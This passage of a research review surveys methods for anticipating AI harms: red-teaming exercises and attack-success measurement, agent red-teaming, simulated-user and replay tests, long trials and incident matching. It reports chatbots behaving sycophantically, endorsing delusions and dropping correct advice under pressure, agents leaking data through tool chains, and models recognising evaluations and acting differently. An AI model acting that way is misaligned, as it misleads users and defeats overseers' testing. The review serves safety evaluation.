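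The American exercise was part of a pilot by NIST, the US standards agency. Participants tried to make a meal planner suggest forbidden ingredients, a travel adviser invent facts, and a television guide reveal spoilers. According to NIST (2025), the spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information. This makes an exercise safe enough for the public, but it removes the later part of the harm path, because learning how a series ends doesn't cause the harm that leaked medical records do.

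The Singapore exercise came closer to ordinary use. IMDA, the government body that organised it, reports in its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* that 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology came from nine countries, and more than 300 people joined online. In workshops beforehand, the specialists named the main kinds of bias in their own countries, including caste in India. They then wrote prompts as ordinary users rather than as attackers, and collected 1,335 biased answers from four models in half a day.

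A single prompt was enough in 86.1% of those cases. IMDA takes this as a sign that bias is easy to find, but the organisers designed the scoring to encourage single prompts, which are easier to turn into automated tests. Such scoring discourages people from looking for harm that develops over a conversation.

Public testers may also know a harm from their own lives. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) recruited 20 graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who face a derogatory stereotype. It notes that such testing repeatedly exposes people to the abuse they are looking for. It is still unclear whether public teams find more than experts, because Kennedy and colleagues do not compare the two on the same models.

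In automated red-teaming, a model writes the prompts, and often another model judges the answers. Many teams combine this with human testing. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to expand the human testers' prompts into a larger set. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), which 11 practitioners tried, lets a tester describe a persona and then adapts prompts to it. The personas resemble the rows of stakeholders in AHA!, but PersonaTeaming produces prompts that can be tried on a real system.

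### How the instructions change the results

Two teams testing the same assistant for the same kind of harm can work from very different instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods (38 manual and 190 automated). They found that the set-ups differed in 13 ways, such as the length of the instructions, the range of harms, and whether the instructions gave examples or defined harm. One exercise simply told people to "make the AI behave badly", while others supplied a classification of harms. Some exercises lasted half an hour and others two weeks.

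They then ran a simulation in which only the instructions changed:

1. They took five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute.
2. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail. The broad version named only the kind of harm, such as physical harm. The intermediate version named a subtype, such as loss of life, and the narrow version added one particular way of causing it. This made 45 variants.
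3. The same model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each variant, and an existing program refined them.
4. Five open models received the attacks, which made 22,500 attempts.
5. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. After technical failures, 20,812 attempts remained.

These are the shares of attempts that succeeded:

| Kind of harm | Broad | Intermediate | Narrow |
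|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Overall, red-teaming found more harm with very broad or very narrow instructions than with intermediate ones. But the increase from intermediate to very narrow instructions came entirely from psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, the success rate fell with each step towards narrower instructions, so the overall pattern is a poor guide for teams writing their own instructions. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a narrow target focuses the search, which helps unless the model has strong safeguards in that area or there is too little harm to find there. For physical harm, 13.9% of the broad attacks on GLM-5.2, a well-guarded model, succeeded, compared with only about 5% of the others.

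Red-teaming instructions that included examples of harm had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without examples. Instructions that explicitly defined harm had a lower success rate than those that didn't (15.1% versus 18.7%). Short and long instructions had higher success rates (18.0% and 19.2%) than medium-length ones (14.9%).

The results on examples and definitions are weaker evidence than the table. Feffer and colleagues assigned the kind of harm and the level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so any other difference among those texts could explain the results. The result for definitions was also the least certain (p = 0.042).

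### Is coverage a design decision?

Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". In their statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, only slightly less than the 1.31 for a typical change of target model. They infer that a low count of harms is evidence about the instructions as well as the model, and that no exercise can rule out harms its instructions omitted. They want teams to publish their instructions, or at least describe them.

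The conclusion is surely right, but it follows more from logic than from these numbers. A success rate measures how often attacks succeed, not how many different harms they reveal, so a hundred successes against one weakness would raise the rate without widening coverage. The effects are also fairly small. Multiplying the odds by 1.24 raises an 18% success rate to about 21%.

A public red-teaming contest on AI agents recorded 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, of which 62,000 succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). All the attempts targeted 44 specified behaviours, so even at this scale the contest provides little evidence about other behaviours.

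Simulated attackers also have limits. According to Feffer and colleagues, the likely reason definitions lowered the yield is that a formal definition may trigger a model's training to refuse. A human tester who read the same definition wouldn't refuse, and might find more harm by knowing what to look for. Unlike models, people also bring experience of a workplace or a neighbourhood, and they get tired. The main patterns held when a much stronger model wrote the attacks, so they are less likely to be a quirk of GLM-4.7-Flash, but this doesn't show that they would hold with human testers. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations can't replace studies with people.

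Whether testers notice the problem with the performance reviews could depend on their instructions. Testers told to look for discriminatory statements would find nothing wrong with either review, but they would see the problem within minutes if told to compare the two and check whether they describe equal work differently.

### Most exercises stop at the output

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that red-teaming exercises "end as soon as harmful content appears". The exercises therefore don't show what people would do with the content or whether they could do it. Vaccaro and colleagues add that reports rarely include a comparison with what people could achieve without AI.

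They are thinking of people who want to do damage. With such users, an exercise may overstate the harm, since a dangerous-looking answer could be useless in practice. It is more likely to understate the harm when users mean well. In the promotion case, no harmful content ever appears, so a tester looking for it would find nothing and report a clean result.

In NIST's pilot, ordinary users tried the same kinds of assistant as the red team. In a questionnaire afterwards, NIST asked them how likely they were to cook the recommended meal or take the recommended trip, and why. NIST's questionnaire for the red-teamers asked how many attacks had worked, how much effort they took, and whether any harmful results fell outside the scenario. Only the ordinary users' answers concern the next step in a harm path, what people do with the assistant's output, and they describe what users intended to do rather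 than what they did.

The two groups could also lead to different impressions of the same application. NIST published example scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk:

| Application | Prepared prompts | Red team | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel adviser | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The television guide did worst with ordinary users, while the meal planner did worst with prepared prompts. There was only one application per task, so this is only a hint that red-team results may not carry over to everyday use.

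A team could go further by testing how people act on the output, a step that red-teaming normally leaves out. After the testers produce two reviews, volunteers acting as a promotion panel could read them in the few minutes a real panel has, and choose. If the same volunteers chose differently when the reviews described the achievements in the same terms, the team would have evidence that the wording affected their decisions.

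### Harm that arises between services

Agents carry out tasks with software tools, so red-teamers can observe their actions as well as their text. *X-AgentRed* (Jung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for harmful outcomes that an agent produces while doing an innocent task. In one of its illustrations, a user asks an agent to email this week's report to the client contact named in a shared document. The agent reads the document, looks up the contact, finds the file, exports it and sends it. Each step is permitted, but together they send an internal report outside the company.

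This is close to the cascades that Neumann and Singh describe, in which each component works but the combination does damage. Nobody can try every combination, so X-AgentRed first maps the tools. For each one, a model lists what the tool needs to run, what it changes and what harm could result. X-AgentRed links two tools if the first can supply something the second needs. It then works backwards from a possible harm to find a sequence of tools that could lead to it, writes an ordinary request and a setting for it, and runs the agent. It varies the sequences that led to harm and repairs those that got stuck.

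The test environment simulated 30 services, such as email, calendars and payments, with 914 tools between them. Jung and colleagues compared X-AgentRed with two earlier methods, STAC and TRACE. Each method produced 250 scenarios for each of four agents. A scenario counted only if two model judges both agreed that a harmful outcome had occurred, that its cause was plausible and that the user's requests were benign:

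| Model behind the agent | X-AgentRed | STAC | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 15 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 35 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45 | 24 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 79 | 31 | 15 |
| Total, out of 1,000 | 192 | 105 | 27 |

Jung and colleagues report a 10.36-fold advantage over TRACE. This figure is the average of four ratios, one of which is 19 to 1 because TRACE found only one case with Claude Opus 4.8. The ratio of the totals is about 7. TRACE also starts from harmful tasks, so the rule that requests must be benign probably disadvantaged it. The comparison with STAC is fairer, and its totals give a ratio of 1.8.

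X-AgentRed also made the agents use more of the available tools, 41.5% on average, compared with 13.9% for STAC and 23.7% for TRACE. Using more tools doesn't necessarily mean finding more causes of failure, because two very different routes can fail for the same reason. Jung and colleagues say that their measures don't count distinct causes.

The 19% total is also not the rate at which ordinary requests lead to harm, because the program wrote each setting so that a chosen cause, such as a misused permission, could produce the harm. It then kept adding user messages until harm occurred or the turns ran out. The judges also often disagreed. Counting a scenario as harmful on one judge's vote would have raised the rate by 15 to 30 percentage points, depending on the agent. This means that for Claude Opus 4.8, the judges disagreed about at least twice as many scenarios as they agreed were harmful.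 Jung and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

X-AgentRed still answers part of the objection, because it checks what changed in the simulated world as well as what the agent wrote. But it doesn't simulate what happens after a leak, such as what the client does with the report and who loses as a result. If a manager had an agent send out the performance reviews, X-AgentRed might reveal that the agent attaches the manager's private notes. It would probably miss the lost promotion, because in that case every file goes to the right person and the panel is not one of the simulated tools.

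*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes red-teaming as particularly difficult when several agents work together, and warns that systems that behave safely in simple settings often fail in more complex ones.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

Red-teamers often summarise an exercise as an attack success rate, and readers then use the rate to decide which model is safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) shows that such comparisons are often invalid for reasons unrelated to safety.

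One reason is the number of tries. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Chouldechova and colleagues found a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The new method's rate was based on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the older method's was based on a single response. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

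The requests may also be less harmful than their label suggests. One collection of 160 "harmful" requests included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering its ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven, and would not in two. A model that answers such questions scores worse, even though its answers are helpful.

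Then there are mistakes by the judge. Let α be the true share of harmful responses, TPR the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. The expected success rate is:

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose that two models each respond harmfully half the time, and that the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. On the first model, it flags 76% of the harmful responses and 16% of the harmless ones, which gives a success rate of 46%. On the second, it flags 90% of the harmful responses and 30% of the harmless ones, which gives a success rate of 60%. The second model looks clearly worse, although the two are equally safe.

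Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how much red-teaming results depend on the evaluator. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they examined, only five had developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. They also had eight common evaluators judge the same 1,040 responses, half from each of two Llama models. Attack success rates for a model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One evaluator found the older model more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%), while another found the newer one more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%). A human annotator saw little difference (4.2% for the older model and 5.0% for the newer).

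The evaluators agreed that 918 of the responses were harmless and that ten were harmful. They split on the other 112, which included most of the responses that the annotator had labelled harmful (39 of 48). The annotator was one of the researchers, working alone, so the labels are a point of reference rather than ground truth.

Wan and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to two different questions: whether the model did what the request asked, and whether the result could plausibly hurt anyone. A model that responds to a request for fake news with an absurd story about a pizza-powered car may have done what was asked without producing anything plausibly harmful. The difficult case for indirect harm is the reverse, where an innocent request gets a suitable answer that still hurts someone. Checking for a refusal does not help in that case, and an evaluator has to know who will read the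 answer to judge its consequences.

These problems affect comparisons, but Chouldechova and colleagues exempt exercises that only set out to show that a behaviour exists, because one well-documented case is enough for that. Someone looking for unfamiliar indirect harms is usually in this position, and would do better to describe the cases than to calculate a rate.

### When an exercise finds nothing

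Failing to find a harm through red-teaming is much weaker evidence than finding one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the absence of identified risks doesn't mean the risks are low. Red teams often miss flaws, especially when they have little access or few resources. Their results can also depend on the choice of testers, the instructions they receive, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools.

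Red-teaming can miss harms that are rare per request but frequent across many users. If 1% of attempts to elicit a harmful result succeeded, a team making 300 independent attempts would still see no successes about 5% of the time (0.99^300). A team that finds none therefore can't confidently exclude a rate just under 1%, which could mean nearly 10,000 harmful results over a million similar requests. This estimate also assumes that the attempts resemble users' requests and that the model behaves the same way during and after testing. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise evaluations and may behave differently in them.

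More attempts would help testers find rare failures of a kind they can recognise, but not harms outside their definition of success. A company could make a million attempts on the assistant that wrote the two performance reviews and truthfully report that it never produced a discriminatory sentence.

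## How can harms that build up over repeated use be caught before release?

A single-turn test sends the assistant one message and scores the reply, so it can miss harms that develop over many conversations. People may come to depend on an assistant, grow surer of a false belief or lose a skill, even if each reply looks acceptable. For example, a manager who has an assistant write every performance review for three years may stop noticing what each employee achieved, and this would not show in any single review, since each one is competent.

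The assistant's behaviour can also change during a conversation, because each reply depends on the earlier messages. *SIM-UT* (2026), which tested medical triage chatbots over WhatsApp, reports a case where a chatbot correctly treated a symptom as an emergency in its first reply. The simulated patient then played the symptom down without adding any medical information, and the chatbot withdrew its advice.

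### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning overly agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

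The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and newer data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good before release, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. The company weighed the good results against the testers' impressions and released the update because the trial users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

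The problem was clear after two days of monitoring. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback, the same weakness that hindsight simulation is meant to correct.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give hands-on testing more weight. Problems with a model's behaviour or personality would be able to block a release even if user trials went well. Some updates would go first to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.

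Flattery shows in a single reply, so a one-turn test would probably have caught it in this case if OpenAI had written one, even though the effect on users takes time to build up. A team that already knows which behaviour leads to a cumulative harm can test for that behaviour quickly. Otherwise, it has to observe people or longer conversations.

### Testing with simulated users

The cheapest way to get a long conversation is to have a model play the user. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues tested nine chatbots this way in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026):

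1. They wrote 30 personas by combining five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or permission to do something risky.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each persona. Its instructions were to stay in character and steer the chatbot towards a failure, without directly requesting instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. A fixed script would be easier to repeat, but it couldn't respond to what the chatbot wrote.
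3. The conversation ran for up to ten exchanges, or until the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed. Each persona met each chatbot three times, which made 810 conversations.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored every reply from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, such as confirming a harmful belief or inviting dependence. A different model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation as a whole.

Replies became more concerning as conversations went on, fastest for personas with mania or psychosis. In the most concerning conversations, a normally supportive habit, such as validating feelings, often reinforced the persona's particular problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored only 1.9 when GPT-5 played the users and did the scoring. All nine models tested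 are now well behind the current best.

The rise could come from the chatbot drifting or from the simulated user, whose job was to cause a failure, pushing harder. To separate the two, Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in the unaltered version. The chatbot's earlier replies therefore explain some of the rise, though the effect is modest.

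Twenty-seven clinicians also rated 488 exchanges. The model's scores correlated with the clinicians' at 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 correlation between clinicians. This supports using a model as the judge, but it also shows how little clinicians agree about what counts as a concerning reply.

### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests models on real users' conversations. Eighteen people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots shared their transcripts. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation, gave each model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages, and scored its reply. They then discarded the reply and moved on to the user's next real message.

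The rate of delusional behaviour by the chatbot, such as endorsing a delusion, was 86.2% in the original transcripts and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. This comparison exaggerates the improvement because the researchers had deliberately picked harmful passages, and almost any new set of replies would look better. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, had a rate of 50.3% when it answered the same messages again. That is a fairer baseline for judging GPT-5.4, and the improvement is still large.

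The main test used stretches of up to 20 messages. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. An extra 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, even after accounting for how the chatbot had already behaved in the conversation, but had no clear effect on sycophancy. The longest conversations in the test by Weilnhammer and colleagues had 20 messages, so tests of that length may miss some of the deterioration.

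A replay can't show how the user would have reacted to different responses. If GPT-5.4 had challenged a belief early on, the real person might have reconsidered or left, but the replay still uses their original next message, as if the challenge had never happened.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

Simulated users do not always react as people would. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with about 1,000 real conversations on the same tasks. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while the six simulators that relied on prompting alone wrote between 309 and 2,102. Simulated users also revealed more about themselves and gave more positive feedback.

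Two studies of agents found that simulated users were more polite or cooperative than real ones, so testing with them would make an assistant look better than it is. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), 39.2% of simulated users' messages contained a "please", an apology or something similar, compared with 19.9% of people's. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators' excessive cooperation raised the agents' success rates above those with real users.

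For false beliefs, it matters more how a user responds to agreement and disagreement. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Huang then compared the person's next message with one written by a simulator based on GPT-6 Luna. These are the shares of messages that pushed back:

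| | After a challenge | After an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |

Real users objected more when the assistant disagreed with them, while Luna, a simulated user, objected mainly when the assistant was wrong. When the assistant endorsed a claim judged incorrect, Luna pushed back 58.1% of the time, compared with 12.2% for real users. In these cases, Luna was often arguing against the belief it was supposed to hold. In a test for delusions, a simulated user like this would itself stop the delusion from escalating, and evaluators would wrongly credit the chatbot.

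Showing Luna examples of real users' messages didn't solve the problem. Simulators based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 distinguished challenges from endorsements about as much as people did, but they pushed back far too often in both cases. Huang used models to label the messages, which adds some uncertainty. Huang sensibly recommends checking every simulator separately.

Asking experts whether a conversation looks real is a weaker check. Clinicians in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues rated 80% of the exchanges as broadly plausible or genuine. But *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a similar test, points out that clinicians may be comparing such conversations with therapy sessions, and people write to chatbots much more directly than they talk to therapists. *AI Psychosis* (2026) built simulated users from people's Reddit posts and measured how closely each one's language resembled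 that of the person it imitated, but a simulated user could match someone's style and still react quite differently to flattery.

### Trials that last for weeks

To measure how repeated use affects people, researchers have to follow them over time. In March 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues), a four-week randomised trial with 981 participants. They asked each participant to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

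On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end, but they also socialised slightly less. The trial can't show that the chatbot caused either change, because everyone used one and the season or holidays could have had the same effect. The comparisons between randomised groups are more reliable. After adjusting for time spent, people who talked about personal topics were a little lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Those who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed.

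In a study by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. The researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores but did not randomly assign how long each person used ChatGPT. A breakup in the second week, for example, could have made someone lonelier and led them to use ChatGPT more.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger British trial that varied the chatbot's personality. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They assigned each of 2,028 adults to talk with one version every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

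In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same weeks, people became sadder about conversations ending, particularly with the warm versions. A month with a warm version also increased people's desire for future AI companionship by 5.8 points compared with a cold one, while a single conversation had no clear effect. This is the best evidence in these trials that a one-session test can give the wrong answer, since it would have shown the warm versions' appeal without the attachment that developed later.

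### Which predicted harms appeared?

Participants in the British trial developed attachment, but their mental health mostly did not get worse. Warm and cold versions of the AI had indistinguishable effects on emotional health, loneliness and social connection. People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations). But they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, while the politics group was better off than people who had only one. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may take time from something more beneficial, although the comparison with the one-conversation group was not randomised.

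Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral one. But they spent no less time with other people, showed no loss of intellectual humility, and didn't become more likely to think themselves better than the average person.

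Of the predicted harms, loneliness has the least support from randomised trials. Unlike the MIT and OpenAI trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared chatbot users with people who played word games instead. After three weeks, it found no significant difference in loneliness or social health, and in the first two weeks the chatbot users had a stronger desire to connect socially. In a six-week trial of an app designed to improve students' wellbeing, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found that loneliness fell faster among students with the app than among those without it. Repeated use evidently isn't harmful in itself, and much depends on what the assistant is designed to do.

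Longer studies may find different effects. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It reports that sustained companionship predicted less interaction with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. This study covers by far the longest period, but nearly two-thirds of the participants dropped out, and nobody was assigned to use or avoid the service. Its statistical correction for dropout can't remove every difference between those who stayed and those who left.

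Trends over time are also easy to misread. In the three-week study in *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people increasingly used their AI for subjective personal questions. The increase was statistically significant among people with a sycophantic AI but not among those with a balanced one. A direct comparison found no significant difference between the two trends (p = 0.990), so these results don't show that sycophancy made the increase larger.

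The trials are far too small to reliably detect rare disasters. If an assistant caused a severe delusion in one user in 10,000 each month, a trial the size of the British one would have about an 82% chance of including no cases. The three largest trials didn't measure loss of skill. A company could test for this by having one group of managers write reviews with the assistant for two months while another group writes them without it. Both groups would then write reviews unaided, and the company would compare how much each manager had noticed.

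### What 1.5 million conversations show

Records of real use are large enough to reveal rare problems. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values, and called this disempowerment potential.

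To protect privacy, models did most of the reading. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential, and summarized what had happened. The researchers grouped similar summaries to find common patterns.

The most common severe problem was potential for false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software. Some conversations also showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048%, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, often acting on it, and in 0.018% they had taken an action that didn't reflect their values. Many of these latter users had sent a message the assistant wrote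 and then regretted it.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 (0.076%) with severe potential for false beliefs. This estimate depends on the accuracy of the classifier that rated the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so many moderate conversations could still have been rated severe. If the classifier rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 76,000. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

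More worryingly, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than average. They also did so for conversations in which they had apparently adopted a false belief, though ratings were lower when they had acted against their values. Users may be grateful for a falsehood they still believe, and can complain only once they know they have been misled. OpenAI had added this kind of rating to GPT-4o's training.

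Observed use can improve predictions by showing which topics carry the most risk, how often a pattern occurs and what real users write. It can also reveal patterns nobody was looking for. For example, when Sharma and colleagues searched for users who treated the AI as a master, they also found users who made the AI call them master.

Studying past conversations can't show what a new model will do, or whether the assistant caused what happened to the user. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations rated by users, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether someone became more dependent over several months. Harm to people outside the conversation is even harder to detect.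 For example, the records could show that a manager accepted two performance reviews without changes, but not that an employee missed a promotion.

### Cost, delay and realism

No single method is cheap, quick and realistic. These are rough judgements:

| Method | Cost | Delay | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Low | Hours or days | Users react, but perhaps not as people would. |
| Replayed conversations | Low, once someone has collected and anonymised them | Hours or days | Users' words are real, but they can't react. |
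| Small user trial with ratings | Moderate | Days or weeks | People are real, but their ratings are immediate. |
| Randomised trial over weeks | High | Months, with recruitment and analysis | People and effects are real, but researchers dictate how people use the assistant. |
| Analysis of real conversations | Moderate | Only after release | Use is real, but its later effects are mostly invisible. |

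The main obstacle to long trials is probably the delay they cause. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks. A four-week trial of each version, with time for recruitment and analysis, could finish just as the next version was ready.

A company can avoid much of this delay by running long trials on a behaviour instead of on every model. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues links sycophancy to lower satisfaction with other people, so a developer can now measure sycophancy in each new model within hours. The British researchers did something similar with warmth, scoring 100 models on how strongly the models sought a relationship and comparing the scores with those of their five versions of Llama. The typical 2025 model matched a setting of about 0.28, on a scale from −1 (coldest) to 1 (warmest), and attachment peaked at 0.5. Newer models scored higher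 on average, so the next ones could be closer to the peak.

This shortcut assumes that a behaviour affects people the same way whichever model shows it. The British results come from one fairly old model used in short daily sessions, so a developer would need a new trial for an assistant that, for example, starts conversations itself or is used throughout the working day.

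## How much of what goes wrong do these methods foresee?

A team that has held workshops, red-teamed the system and run a trial will have a long list of harms, but it won't know how many are missing. Researchers can estimate a list's coverage by matching predictions to incidents, comparing lists that separate teams made for the same system, or collecting ideas until new ones stop appearing. Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals, which have used FMEA since the 1990s and keep records of their own errors.

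### Matching predictions to incidents

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) tested the method at two English teaching hospitals. A team at each hospital used it to analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. The researchers then took 22 relevant incidents from the hospitals' reporting system. The teams had listed the type of failure behind 13 (59%). Seven of the nine incidents they missed were omitted doses, the most common failure in the records.

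The incidents dated from January 2006 to January 2009 and the teams met in 2009, so the teams had overlooked a problem that their own hospitals had already recorded several times. The 59% is based on only 22 incidents, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 77%.

A cancer centre near Liverpool got a similar result. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021), seven staff members spent about 30 hours in total on an FMEA of radiotherapy for lung cancer and listed 36 failure modes. The list accounted for 25 (66%) of the 38 incidents that colleagues had reported in this service over two years. Six of the other 13 were delays, three were problems with appointment times, and two were scans that nobody took when they were due. The team added four failure modes to its list as a result.

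In both studies, people mostly overlooked things that happened late or not at all. One likely reason is that an FMEA goes through a process step by step, which encourages a team to imagine each step going wrong more than being skipped. In the performance-review case, the assistant never asked what each employee had achieved.

The result also depends on what counts as a match. The radiotherapy list had an entry for a planner producing a plan that the machine can't deliver. In one of the 13 incidents that Gilmore and Rowbottom counted as unforeseen, a technical fault produced such a plan. They presumably didn't count it as a match because the cause was different, but a more lenient judge could have. A team can raise its apparent coverage by writing vaguer entries. An entry like "the assistant gives bad advice" would match hundreds of incidents without helping anyone prevent them.

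### Twenty-three language models and one matching system

In *From Output to Process* (KICSS 2025), Morozumi and Hayashi scored risk scenarios written by language models against real incidents. The scenarios concerned CrossConnect, an AI system that had paired 28 participants in a Japanese television company's project to connect people from cities and the regions. Each of 23 models read the same description of the system and wrote 25 scenarios in each of three runs. One expert then compared the 1,725 scenarios with the project's incident reports and emails.

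The hit rate is the share of a model's scenarios that match a recorded incident. Scenarios counted as unusable if they contradicted the description, were too abstract to act on, or described a general IT risk. These are some of the results:

| Model | Hit rate | Unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick Turbo | 58.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.0% | 12.0% |
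| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 16.0% | 33.3% |
| o4-mini | 9.3% | 50.7% |

The hit rate in the first row is the percentage of a model's scenarios that matched an incident, so the best model's 58% doesn't mean that it foresaw 58% of what went wrong. Suppose the project had recorded ten incidents. A model that described one of them, a software bug, 25 times would have a hit rate of 100% despite missing the other nine. A model that described all ten once each, along with 15 harms that never occurred, would have a hit rate of only 40%.

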